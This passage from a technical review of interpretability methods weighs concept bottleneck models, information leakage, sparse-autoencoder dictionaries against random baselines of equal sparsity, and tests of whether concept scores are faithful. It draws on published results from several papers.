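| Share of activity in the top ten concepts | 13.3% | 6.7% | 49.9% | 10.3% |
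| Average correlation between concepts | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Drop from removing top ten rather than random concepts | 28 points | 37 points | 40 points | 5 points |

The model and the control perform almost equally well. The 0.8-point difference on GoEmotions is smaller than the variation between runs, and the control is ahead by 1.1 points on another measure, the average area under the precision–recall curve. The architecture therefore accounts for almost all of the accuracy, and the penalties make the concepts more concentrated and less repetitive.

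The last row shows how much the prediction relies on its ten most important concepts. The control's low figure on AG News seems to confirm Ranjbar and colleagues' interpretation that the penalties create concepts the classifier depends on. On GoEmotions, however, the control has the higher figure. This reversal supports their caution that the test doesn't measure meaning.

We also can't learn much about leakage from this comparison. Neither version trains on concept labels, and the researchers use language models to name the concepts afterwards, so during training there are no names to compare the scores' information with. For a CBM with labelled concepts, the equivalent control would set the weight of the concept loss to zero and change nothing else. We can't credit the concept loss with any accuracy that the CBM shares with this unlabelled version.

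A more direct option is to limit the information in each score. Standardise the scores to variance 1 and add independent, normally distributed noise with variance $\sigma^2$ before the final layer, in training and in testing. By a standard result in information theory, one score can then convey at most

$$\tfrac12 \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\right) \text{ bits}$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1/3$ this is one bit, as much as a perfect yes-or-no answer. A 16-number vector carries the same total if the noise on each number has a variance of about 11. Adding this noise to both models at equal NEC would remove most of the advantage of finely graded scores or long vectors. It wouldn't stop class-conditioned labels, because they need very little information per concept.

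### When extra information is acceptable

Parisini and colleagues write that some leakage may be acceptable, depending on the use, especially when the concept loss has enough weight that the decision still depends mostly on the concepts themselves. A more accurate model with slightly impure scores may well be better for an app that names birds and lists a few visible features as a rough guide.

The accuracy gained from the extra information depends on the final layer. Parisini and colleagues compared soft CBMs, which pass on probabilities and train everything jointly, with hard CBMs, which pass on a yes or no for each concept and train the two layers separately. Both used the same number of concepts. When the final layer could represent the true relation between concepts and classes, accuracies differed by at most about a point, usually in favour of the hard model. When it couldn't, the soft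 model was much more accurate.

| Dataset | Soft, suitable final layer | Hard, suitable final layer | Soft, linear layer too simple | Hard, linear layer too simple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TabularToy | 98.8% | 99.0% | 77.6% | 71.3% |
| dSprites | 93.5% | 94.4% | 98.3% | 92.8% |
| 3dshapes | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 85.4% |

On the harder 3dshapes task, a linear layer trained on perfect concepts reaches only 85.9% accuracy, so the soft model's 99.8% must depend on information that the true concepts don't provide in a linear form. A more flexible final layer might reach the same accuracy without leakage, but it would lose the simple list of contributions that makes a linear layer attractive. These tasks are synthetic, and the trade-off may differ on photographs.

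Leakage is hardest to justify when people act on individual concepts. An oncologist who corrects a tumour's grade expects the prediction to change because of the grade, but if the grade's score also contains information about the stage, the correction changes that information too.

Even users who welcome the extra information need a fair comparison to choose a model. If the new model passes on probabilities or vectors, its baseline should too. Otherwise, a gain at equal concept counts may come from a change that researchers could have made to the older model without adding concepts.

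## Do concepts found by sparse autoencoders beat random features of equal sparsity?

Concepts found by sparse autoencoders (SAEs) usually beat random features of equal sparsity, but the margin depends on the task and on how random the control features are. The comparison matters most for models like DN-CBM, which feed SAE units directly into a classifier. An SAE can have tens of thousands of units, and a classifier choosing among that many will find a few that fit almost any label.

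### How a large dictionary helps by itself

If the feature vectors of two classes differ along one direction, with means six standard deviations apart, a score along that direction separates the classes almost perfectly. Now suppose the features vary equally in 100 dimensions and the classifier can use only one direction, chosen from a random set. The best of 100 random directions has a cosine of about 0.25 with the right one, so the means are 1.5 standard deviations apart along it, and a cut-off halfway between them classifies 77% of cases correctly. The best of 73,728 has a cosine of about 0.4, which raises accuracy to 88%.

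The second dictionary performs better only because it is larger. This advantage persists on a held-out test set because the chosen direction is partly aligned with the correct one. An SAE, like any other concept layer, therefore needs a random baseline of the same size.

### Building the random dictionary

Draw as many random directions $r_j$ of length 1 as the SAE has units. For a feature vector $z$, unit $j$ has the activation

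$$h_j = \begin{cases} r_j^\top z & \text{if } r_j^\top z > \theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

To compare the two dictionaries at equal capacity, researchers can run both on the same inputs and adjust the threshold $\theta$ until the dictionaries have the same average number of active units. They can then train the same classifier on each, with the same rule for selecting units and the same number of weights per class, and repeat the comparison with several random draws.

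With 131,072 units and an average of 128 active, each unit fires on about one input in 1,024. If the projections are normally distributed, $\theta$ is about 3.1 standard deviations.

However, a single threshold matches the SAE's sparsity only on average. In this example, an input vector 20% longer than usual would activate about 650 units, and one 20% shorter would activate about seven. One remedy is to keep only the highest-scoring random units on each input, exactly as many as the SAE activates. Another is to pair each random unit with an SAE unit and set the random unit's threshold so that both fire on the same share of inputs.

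### Matching symbols without a classifier

In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026) built such a dictionary with a single threshold. Their task is matching rather than classification. For example, given a theorem in Lean 4, the method must find the same theorem in HOL Light, another language for computer-checked mathematics.

The method passes each symbol through the language model Gemma-2-9B and encodes the result with an SAE of 131,072 units. It then multiplies each unit's activation by a rarity weight, which is zero for a unit that fires on every symbol, and ranks the candidates by cosine similarity. The random dictionary has the same number of units and averages 122.6 active units per token, compared with 127.8 for the SAE.

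The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, where a correct match scores 1 if it comes first, 1/2 if second, and so on. "Hidden state" means the language model's own features. NELL and DBpedia are databases of general knowledge, and the last row is for matching terms used to describe conferences.

| Task | Hidden state | Random, unweighted | SAE, unweighted | Random, weighted | SAE, weighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
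| Lean 4 to Isabelle | 0.912 | 0.845 | 0.882 | 0.865 | 0.961 |
| Lean 4 to Metamath | 0.210 | 0.156 | 0.095 | 0.146 | 0.661 |
| Lean 4 to HOL Light | 0.539 | 0.484 | 0.493 | 0.349 | 0.898 |
| NELL to DBpedia | 0.931 | 0.901 | 0.938 | 0.901 | 0.976 |
| Chinese to English terms | 0.650 | 0.482 | 0.404 | 0.533 | 0.754 |

With rarity weighting, the SAE significantly beats the random dictionary in 16 of 17 comparisons and ties in the other. Without the weighting, the random dictionary wins on Metamath and on all three language pairs tested. A few SAE units that fire on almost everything dominate the unweighted similarities. One of them, which an automatic labeller named "mathematical or programming notation", is among the five largest contributions in 99% of the matches examined.

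The control has a flaw that could affect the weighted results. The random dictionary has a median of only 50 active units per token, far below its mean, and 11% of its units never fire on the calibration sample. The rarity weights depend on how often each unit fires, so the two dictionaries also differ in their weights. Giving every random unit the firing rate of an SAE unit would fix most of these problems. It probably wouldn't close the gap of 0.5 on Metamath, but it might well narrow the gaps of about 0.1.

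The result also provides little evidence about chance matches in classification. The rarity weights use no labels, so the method, unlike a trained classifier, cannot search the random dictionary for units that happen to suit the task.

### SAEs with frozen random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) included a classifier in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs with 73,728 units on the language model Gemma-2-2B and compared them with versions in which one part stays at or near its random starting values. A "frozen decoder" fixes the directions that rebuild the feature vector. A "soft-frozen decoder" lets each direction move but keeps its cosine similarity with the starting direction at 0.8 or more. A "frozen encoder" fixes the directions that compute the activations, so training changes only the thresholds and the decoder.

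Each test for a concept, such as the sentiment of a text, used a linear classifier trained on the one or five units whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. Another test was causal editing, which swaps unit values between two inputs to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without disturbing others. All versions in the table average 160 active units.

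| Version | One unit | Five units | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 72.1% | 84.9% | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 69.2% | 79.7% | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 65.9% | 72.3% | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 63.8% | 73.1% | 0.64 |

The abstract reports that the baselines "match" trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 on classification and 0.73 on editing, against 0.72 on both for the trained SAEs. These are the best baseline scores on each task, and they come from different versions. The 0.69 is from the frozen decoder, which does poorly on editing, and the 0.73 is from the soft-frozen decoder, which does poorly on classification.

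More importantly, only one of the three versions computes its activations with random directions. A classifier takes the activations as input, and in both decoder baselines these come from a fully trained encoder. The soft-frozen decoder isn't very random either. A cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by 37°, which is enough to give it a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction. By a rough calculation, the best of 73,728 random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.09 with that learned direction.

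The frozen encoder is therefore the closest of the three to the random dictionary described above, and it does clearly worse than a trained SAE. The trained version leads by 7 to 11 points with one unit and by 9 to 12 with five, across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two types of SAE. Unlike most of the leads in image classification, this one doesn't shrink when the budget grows from one unit to five. Still, a single random unit reaches 64%, well above guessing, which makes a reported accuracy of 72% much less impressive.

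Across all frozen versions, layers and models, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons using one unit and in 20 of 30 on editing. With only three runs per version, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the trained and frozen versions perform equally well.

Defenders of SAEs can object that groups of units, rather than single units, represent a concept. Korznikov and colleagues reply that people label and edit units one at a time, and that trained SAEs also have only a modest lead with five units. They report a lead of 3.0% to 7.9% over the best frozen version in each setting, but the lead over the frozen encoder alone is larger. They present their results as a criticism of current tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

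The CLIP comparison is the closest to concept bottleneck models, but it includes only example images for trained and random units, with no scores. In two of the four layers, some trained units look clearer than random ones. In the other two, many trained units are ambiguous.

A different control randomises the backbone instead of the dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Heap and colleagues, which found that SAEs produce features even from transformers with random weights. This can happen because a random network still passes on information about its input words, and a unit that responds to one word can look meaningful. A unit that looks meaningful therefore isn't proof that the backbone learned the concept.

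### SAE probes against ordinary probes

A trained dictionary can beat a random one and still be no better than using the backbone's features directly. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. The SAE probes are logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 SAE units that differ most between the two answers. The ordinary probes apply five standard methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, to Gemma-2-9B's hidden state.

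They imitated a practitioner who tries every available method and keeps the one that does best on validation data. Adding SAE probes to the available methods changed the choice on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Some of those 14 probes had presumably scored best on the validation data by chance.

Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help more under difficult conditions, because a short list of meaningful units should be easier to learn from. They reduced the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer rare, and flipped up to half of the training labels. SAE probes did not improve average performance in any of these settings. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

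The SAE probe and logistic regression differ in capacity, which mostly disadvantages the SAE. Its probe gets at most 128 inputs, while logistic regression gets the entire hidden state. SAE probes improved as they used more units, so part of their deficit may come from the input limit. The ordinary probe shows what a classifier could achieve without concepts, and a random dictionary with the same 128-unit limit would show how much of the SAE probe's performance comes from training the dictionary.

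Yang and colleagues respond that SAEs do help with matching once the units are weighted by rarity. With those weights, the SAE beats the hidden state of Gemma-2-9B on all 12 of their tasks. This is compatible with the findings on probes, because a probe learns from labels which directions to ignore. Matching has no labels, so it gains more from having units whose frequency shows which ones are uninformative. But the result doesn't show that SAEs help with classification, where they gave no advantage even with very small training sets.

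### Larger dictionaries on annotated images

Kantamneni and colleagues also found that dictionary size hardly affected their probes, while SAEs with more active units gave better probes. Better probes don't necessarily mean better concepts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compared SAE units directly with human labels, using the 312 attributes of CUB's birds and the 80 object types in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

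They trained four types of SAE on CLIP and DINOv2 features, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 units. For each attribute, they searched for up to three units that together fire on just the images with that label. They scored each match by F1, which combines the share of firings that are correct with the share of labelled images found. They then subtracted the F1 of an untrained SAE of equal size, because an untrained SAE's F1 rises steadily with dictionary size on both datasets and with both CLIP and DINOv2.

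After this correction, a larger dictionary no longer always helps. On CUB with CLIP features, one of the four SAE types peaks at 256 units and another at 512. The TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of units active, improves up to 2,048, and the fourth improves up to 4,096. On COCO, the scores mostly rise and then level off.

Klotz and colleagues then checked whether the matched units respond to the attribute itself. They used an image generator to make 2,933 pairs of bird pictures in which one attribute changes, such as a plain breast becoming spotted, and 2,534 pairs of scenes in which one type of object disappears. A good unit should switch on when its attribute appears and off when it disappears. Untrained SAEs score almost zero on this test. For TopK SAEs on CUB, the score peaks early and drops sharply, although the match with the labels keeps improving. On COCO, three of the four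 SAE types score worse at the largest sizes.

A likely reason is that a larger dictionary can split a concept across several units. One general "yellow belly" unit may become separate units for yellow goldfinches, yellow warblers and so on. Three of these can still match the label fairly well, because yellow bellies usually occur in those species. But if someone edits an image to make a sparrow's belly yellow, these units may all fail to fire. The general unit can also remain but not fire on goldfinches, because a more specific unit already does.

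Another problem with CUB is that it has only about 6,000 training photographs, which is few for 4,096 units. For two of the SAE types, reconstruction of the test images gets worse as the dictionary grows, which Klotz and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The decline on CUB may come partly from the small dataset. The decline also depends on the backbone. With DINOv2, the edited-image scores fall less, and for one SAE type they keep rising up to the largest sizes.

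They also fixed the dictionary at 1,024 units and varied the number of active units from 8 to 128. On CUB, the match with the labels was best at 16 or 32 and fell sharply above that. On COCO, it stayed stable up to 32 and then fell. Results on the edited scenes were best at 32, while those on the edited birds tended to be better with fewer active units but were sometimes erratic.

Part of the drop in the match at 128 could come from the correction itself. If a unit fires on a share $q$ of images, independently of an attribute present on a share $p$, its expected F1 is roughly

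$$\frac{2pq}{p+q}$$

The average CUB attribute is present in about 10% of images. With 32 of 1,024 units active, $q$ is 3% and the formula gives 0.05. With 128 active, $q$ is 12.5% and the formula gives 0.11. An untrained SAE would therefore score higher with 128 active units than with 32, and the difference between the trained and untrained SAEs would shrink even if the trained one stayed just as good. The edited scenes don't have this problem, so the decline there above 32 active units is better evidence that too many active units hurt.

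### How few SAE units does a classifier need?

For images, Stammer and colleagues select AnyBottle's concepts from a dictionary of 8,192 SAE units, guided by a "teacher", a small neural network trained on the same backbone. In each round, the method finds the images where the current concepts reproduce the teacher's output worst. It then looks for units that fire on regions the teacher relies on but the current model does not use, and adds the unit that best explains the remaining error.

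On five of six image datasets, AnyBottle uses 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear probe on the same SAE dictionary. On the sixth, ISIC-7 (images of skin lesions), it uses about half as many. Its concepts are at least as consistent as the probe's on four of the six datasets, where consistency is how much the images or image regions that most strongly activate a concept resemble each other.

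The ratio of 16 to 60 comes from unequal budgets. The probe trains on all 8,192 units, and its concept count is the number of units that fire on at least five test images. That count doesn't measure how many units the probe needs. A probe trained with a sparsity penalty at AnyBottle's budget might lose little accuracy.

A better comparison is with a version of AnyBottle that adds randomly chosen units from the same SAE. The gap is the difference in accuracy from the teacher, in percentage points. Consistency refers to image regions.

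| Dataset | Concepts, AnyBottle | Gap | Consistency | Concepts, random choice | Gap | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagenette (10 easy classes) | 34 | +0.3 | 0.44 | 185 | +0.2 | 0.27 |
| Dogs-10 | 37 | −1.8 | 0.34 | 129 | −1.4 | 0.28 |
| Machines-15 | 110 | +0.3 | 0.40 | 265 | +0.4 | 0.31 |
| Mixed-20 (animals and machines) | 76 | −0.3 | 0.43 | 150 | −0.9 | 0.34 |
| Flowers-102 | 166 | +1.1 | 0.27 | 231 | +1.0 | 0.24 |
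| ISIC-7 | 447 | −2.2 | 0.29 | 428 | −11.7 | 0.21 |

On the first five datasets, random choice reaches almost the same accuracy with 1.4 to 5.4 times as many concepts. Careful selection therefore reduces the number of concepts needed, but by far less than a factor of 16 to 60. ISIC-7 is the only dataset where the two versions have nearly equal numbers of concepts, and there careful selection raises accuracy by 9.5 points. The selected concepts are also more consistent on all six datasets.

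The concept count also depends on how the dictionary is trained. Stammer and colleagues fine-tune the SAE so that the teacher makes the same predictions from its reconstructed features. Without this step, AnyBottle needs 81 concepts instead of 34 on Imagenette and 404 instead of 166 on Flowers-102. The fine-tuned units may carry more information about the classes. Restricting each unit to a yes-or-no value also raises the count on every dataset, for example from 34 to 90 on Imagenette.

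AnyBottle also works on text. With a trained teacher, it reaches 90.4% accuracy on AG News with about 94 concepts, the same as a probe with 31,477 active units. On PubMed-20k, where the task is to label the role of each sentence in a medical abstract, it reaches 76.0% with 100 concepts, compared with 73.6% for the probe. With a weaker teacher, a small language model prompted to name the class, it reaches only 70.5% on AG News, compared with 88.3% for the probe, so a short list of concepts can reproduce the teacher's mistakes.

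Choosing random units from a trained SAE tests AnyBottle's selection step, but not the SAE. Testing the SAE would require running AnyBottle on a random dictionary with 8,192 units and the same 12 active units per image patch. AnyBottle searches thousands of candidates for the ones that best predict the teacher, so it would find some useful random units too. The comparison should use a pretrained SAE as well as a fine-tuned one, because fine-tuning gives the trained dictionary class information that the random one lacks.

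## Does higher accuracy with equally many concepts show that the concepts are right?

Higher accuracy with equally many concepts doesn't show that the concepts are right. If you shuffle the names of the concepts in any trained CBM, so that the score once called "yellow belly" is now called "webbed feet", the predictions, accuracy, bank size, NEC and whole accuracy curve stay the same, but the explanations are now wrong. An equal-capacity control can show that one concept layer is more useful for the task than another, but not that its concepts are faithful, meaning that each score tracks the presence of the thing it names.

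Schmalwasser and colleagues give a formal version. They call a concept layer faithful if its weights $\theta$ minimise the expected error of its scores on images from the task:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)}\big[\mathcal{L}(\hat c_\theta(x),\, c)\big]$$

Here $c$ denotes the true concept values for image $x$, $\hat c_\theta(x)$ denotes the model's scores, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss. The definition doesn't include the final layer, so it doesn't depend on class accuracy. But it does depend on what information the backbone keeps. If the backbone discards belly colour, the best available "yellow belly" score is a guess, and a layer that gives the best possible guess still counts as faithful. In practice one has to measure how often the scores are right.

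### Synthetic shapes with known concepts

Checking whether the concepts are right is easiest when the true concepts are known for every image. Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a configurable set of computer-drawn objects from *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024). In their version, each object has a shape, a colour and a texture, as in "red striped square". They trained a small network to identify objects in images containing several objects, then froze it and used it as the backbone for a new 36-class task with one object per image.

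Each concept layer then had two final layers. One learned from the concept scores in the usual way. The other, the oracle final layer, used the correct rule for mapping true concepts to classes, so it couldn't adapt to a "red" score that meant something else.

| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Learned final layer | Oracle final layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True labels, single objects | 100% | 100% | 100% |
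| True labels, several objects that all have the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| True labels, several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| True labels, abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 (another vision-language model here) | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO (an object detector) | 85% | 100% | 4% |

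The first four rows are post-hoc CBMs, the next three are LF-CBMs and the last is VLG-CBM. All eight have almost perfect accuracy with a learned final layer, but with the oracle, LF-CBM with CLIP labels drops to 54% and VLG-CBM to 4%, barely above the 2.8% expected from random guessing.

Concept accuracy doesn't predict the oracle result well either. Each image shows one shape, one colour and one texture, so most concepts are absent, and a layer that rarely marks any as present still has high accuracy. That probably explains how VLG-CBM gets 85% of its concepts right but almost none of its classes. In the second row, concept accuracy is low but the oracle result is good. A score trained on several red objects may be too low for a single one, but if the same happens to every colour, red still has the highest score and the oracle still picks it.

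The oracle is a harsh test for the same reason. If the "red" scores rank the images correctly but are all too high compared with the "blue" scores, the oracle makes mistakes that a simple correction to each concept's scale would remove. Such mistakes could account for some of LF-CBM's 45-point loss with CLIP labels. Adjusting each concept's scale on a few labelled images before applying the oracle would show how much.

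The abstract patterns also illustrate that concepts learned from one kind of image may not carry over to another. Schmalwasser and colleagues measure the mismatch by training a classifier to tell the two sets of images apart. If its error rate is $\epsilon$, the estimated distance between the sets is $2(1-2\epsilon)$, which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. Across pairs of Elements image sets, the correlation between this distance and the loss in concept accuracy was above 0.9. Measuring the distance requires no concept labels for the target images, so anyone who takes concepts from a separate labelled collection can do it.

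### Why random label errors did so little harm

The predictions of the layer trained with 25% random noise match only 75% of its training labels but 98% of the true ones, so the layer evidently did not fit most of the noise.

To see why, let $\tilde c$ be the labels used in training and $z$ the backbone features. For a linear concept layer with a standard loss, training stops when the remaining errors are uncorrelated with the features:

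$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat c - \tilde c)\, z^\top\big] = 0$$

The slope of the loss on the true labels at that point is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat c - c)\, z^\top\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat c - \tilde c)\, z^\top\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c - c)\, z^\top\big]$$

The first term on the right is zero, which leaves only the errors in the labels, $\tilde c - c$. If these errors are unrelated to the features, the slope is zero and the layer is as good as one trained on true labels. But if a labeller reports "boat" whenever a photograph contains water, its errors occur where the features for water are active, and the layer learns to detect water. Training on more photographs labelled in the same way only makes the layer more confident in these wrong predictions.

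Random flips don't quite meet this condition, because a flip can only lower a 1 or raise a 0. If each label flips with probability $p$, the average label for an image is

$$p + (1-2p)\,P(c=1\mid x)$$

If each label is flipped with probability $p = 0.25$, a concept that is certainly present has an average label of 0.75, and one that is certainly absent has 0.25. The scores move closer together but stay in the same order, and a cut-off at 0.5 still separates them. So random flips don't change the yes-or-no answer, if there is enough data to estimate these averages.

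Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, flipped concept labels at random while training a whole image network on about 5,000 bird photographs from CUB. Class accuracy fell from 74.3% to 50.4% with 20% of labels flipped, and to 4.0% with 40% flipped. A likely reason is that some concepts are rare. If 250 of 5,000 photographs show a concept, flipping 40% of the labels leaves 150 correct "yes" labels alongside about 1,900 false ones. A large network can also memorise individual wrong labels, which a linear layer on a frozen backbone can hardly do.

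The noise also damaged the final layer. When Park, Mun and colleagues replaced every predicted concept with its true value, the model trained with 40% noise classified 53.1% of the birds correctly, compared with 99.8% for the model trained on clean data. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a different training loss keeps concept scores much more accurate under the same kind of noise.

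### How far the Elements result carries

VLG-CBM's 4% is mostly due to Grounding DINO's difficulty with geometric shapes. The detector was trained on natural photographs, and Schmalwasser and colleagues write that it struggles to detect these concepts at all. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared the detector's labels with reference annotations on several datasets. On Shapes3d, another synthetic dataset, precision (the share of "yes" labels that are correct) was 18% and recall (the share of present concepts found) was 64%. On CUB, they were 97% and 90%.

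The CUB figures may be inflated. If Debole and colleagues compared VLG-CBM's class-conditioned labels with class-level annotations, high precision would be almost automatic.

Systematic errors also occur with real photographs. Schmalwasser and colleagues checked 50 CUB concepts and found that the errors of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO were all significantly correlated with backbone features.

They also propose ranking labellers by the strength of this correlation, but their own results go against this. On Elements, Grounding DINO has the weakest average correlation (0.142), followed by CLIP (0.152) and DINOv3 (0.155). Their oracle accuracies are 4%, 54% and 78%, respectively, which gives the opposite ranking. The differences in correlation are tiny, and a correlation doesn't depend on how large the errors are, so it is a poor way to choose between labellers whose error rates differ.

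### One vocabulary, four outcomes

Debole and colleagues gave several models the same list of concepts, so the number of concepts was the same for each. For CUB, they used 112 concepts and reported class F1 and a concept score. Class F1 combines precision and recall for the bird species, and the concept score measures how well a model ranks images with a concept above images without it.

| Model | Class F1 | Concept score |
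| --- | --- | --- |
| CBM trained on expert labels | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| LF-CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| LaBo | 0.27 | 0.25 |

LF-CBM nearly matches the expert-labelled CBM in species accuracy, but its concepts are far worse. Choosing between LF-CBM and VLG-CBM by species accuracy would also favor LF-CBM, whose concepts are much less faithful. LaBo does poorly on both species and concepts, though it was the only model without a backbone trained on birds. The clearest case of right concepts with low accuracy is the earlier classifier that used people's own annotations of each photograph and identified only 37.5% of the species.

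Debole and colleagues describe the concept scores as areas under the ROC curve, for which guessing gives 0.5, so LF-CBM's score of 0.25 would mean that it ranks images backwards. They may have rescaled the measure. The large gaps between models are more trustworthy than the exact values.

### Clarity

Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, combine accuracy and concept quality in one number. Sparsity $S$ is the share of concepts that are inactive on an image, precision $P$ is the share of active concepts that annotators also marked as present, and $A$ is class accuracy. Clarity is their harmonic mean:

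$$\text{Clarity} = \frac{3}{\dfrac1S + \dfrac1P + \dfrac1A}$$

A harmonic mean stays close to its smallest value, so high accuracy can't make up for wrong concepts. Two of the models tested on CUB come close to an equal-capacity comparison. Both select from the same 312 attributes, use the same CLIP backbone and switch concepts off with the same method. One takes its concept scores from CLIP's text similarities, the other from a predictor trained on human labels.

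| | CLIP similarities | Trained predictor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Class accuracy | 76.4% | 77.5% |
| Active concepts per image | about 14 | about 11 |
| Precision | 18% | 54% |
| Yes-or-no concept accuracy | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Clarity | 0.38 | 0.72 |

Accuracy differs by one point, but precision differs by a factor of three. Since the average attribute is present in about 10% of photographs, a precision of 18% is less than twice what picking concepts at random would give. Yes-or-no accuracy doesn't show this, because answering "no" to all 312 attributes would be right about 90% of the time. LF-CBM, retrained with the CUB attributes, reached 70.1% accuracy with a precision of 17%.

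The single score combining accuracy, sparsity and precision also has problems. Sparsity is a share of the concept bank, so adding concepts that never fire raises it. Precision ignores concepts that the model misses. Some published scores also don't follow from the formula. For example, a standard CBM in the paper's comparison has 61.7% accuracy, 93.6% sparsity and 65.3% precision, which gives 0.71, not the published 0.63. With the corrected score, the CBM would nearly tie with the paper's best model, and the CBM's concepts are more precise. Reporting the three parts separately avoids these problems.

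Panousis and Marcos also showed 50 people the active concepts for 30 images each and asked whether the model had probably classified each image correctly. Average trust had a correlation of 0.97 with Clarity, 0.94 with precision alone and −0.47 with accuracy. The p-values imply that only eight models were compared, too few to say that Clarity correlates more strongly with trust than precision does. The study also reports how much people trusted each model, but not whether they could spot its mistakes.

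### Does the score depend on the right part of the image?

A concept score can agree with the annotations and still be based on the wrong evidence. In the usual CUB labels, every photograph of a species gets the same 112 concept labels, so a model that recognises the species can predict them all correctly, including those for the wings, without using the wings in the image.

Saralajew and colleagues found that these class-level labels match the annotations of individual photographs on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Legs may be hidden, for example, or a female may lack the male's colours. A model that predicted only what each photograph shows would score about 82% on the class-level labels. Park, Mun and colleagues' clean model scores 96.5%, so part of its concept accuracy must come from recognising species.

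Concept scores carry less information about the species, beyond the concepts themselves, when they are computed from features that each cover only a small patch of the image. When Saralajew and colleagues replaced a ResNet-50 with such a network, a separate classifier's accuracy at predicting species from the concept scores dropped from 72% to 43%, close to the 37.5% from human annotations. Even then, the scores for body, wing and tail concepts tended to be highest at the head, which is apparently a good guide to the species.

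Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, tried to remove this behaviour through training. Their model, EA-CBM, computes a map of evidence for each concept and averages the map to get the score. Training uses human annotations of each part's location to move the evidence into the right region. It also penalises the model if blurring out that region doesn't lower the concept's score more than removing a different region of the same object.

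They evaluate location with a heat map of the areas that raise the score. It counts as a hit on CUB if a window of 90 by 90 pixels around the map's peak contains the annotated part. For dependence, they erase the part, erase regions of about the same size elsewhere on the bird, and count how often erasing the part lowers the score more. Guessing gives 50%. Four versions of EA-CBM on CUB have the same architecture and the same 312 concepts:

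| Extra training | Class accuracy | Concept mAP | Heat-map hits | Part matters more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.2% | 32.8% | 17.8% | 66.3% |
| Location only | 86.1% | 32.1% | 98.2% | 66.6% |
| Erasing only | 86.5% | 32.9% | 23.5% | 95.2% |
| Both | 85.9% | 32.0% | 98.4% | 96.1% |

The models were built with equal capacity and their accuracy varies by 0.6 points, but the evidence behind their scores differs greatly. Comparing their accuracy could not have revealed this difference at any budget.

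In the two middle rows, training on location moves nearly every heat map to the right place but does not make the score depend more on the part. Training with erased regions increases that dependence without correcting the heat maps. The two can change separately because the backbone is a transformer, whose features at one location can contain information from the whole image. A convincing heat map is therefore weak evidence that a concept uses the highlighted region.

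Concept mAP (mean average precision), which measures how well the scores rank photographs with an attribute above those without it, stays at about 32% in all four versions. That is well above the roughly 10% expected from guessing, but the scores are still far from reliable. The full model nearly always focuses on the belly when scoring "yellow belly", but it often gets the colour wrong.

The location test is lenient, since its window covers 16% of the image and a peak near the part counts as correct. The erasing test favours a model that trained on something similar, although training blurred the region and the test fills it with a plain colour. Each version also had only one run. These weaknesses could not plausibly account for gaps of 30 to 80 points.

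### Matching the test to the failure

Each of these failures leaves class accuracy intact, and most also pass at least one check of the concepts.

| What is wrong | What can still look good | Test that detects it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The score learned something other than its name | Yes-or-no concept accuracy | Oracle final layer, or precision on labelled images |
| The concept examples were a different kind of image | Accuracy on those examples | A classifier that tries to tell the two sets apart |
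| The score recognises the class and implies its typical concepts | Accuracy on class-level labels | Labels for individual images |
| The score depends on another part of the image | The heat map | Erasing the part and a matched control region |
| The score uses the right part but not the named attribute | The heat map and the erasing test | Editing only the attribute, such as the belly's colour |
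| The score is right but carries extra class information | All of the above | A leakage score |

Concept accuracy and leakage are separate. In the Elements experiment, the concept layer trained on single objects made no concept errors, but its learned final layer still used extra information, as measured by an existing leakage score. Conversely, a layer with wrong concepts has no leakage by that score when the final layer is the oracle.

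Real tasks rarely have an exact rule from concepts to classes, so the oracle needs a substitute. One option is a final layer trained on human concept labels, with the same number of weights per class as the model under test. This would be a weak test on CUB, where even correct values for every concept identify few species, and a better one on tasks where the concepts nearly determine the class.

Precision is easier to check. If people label the active concepts on about 400 randomly chosen test images, the estimated precision will usually be within five percentage points of the true value. The same images can be used to compare two models at equal NEC, and neither model needs retraining.
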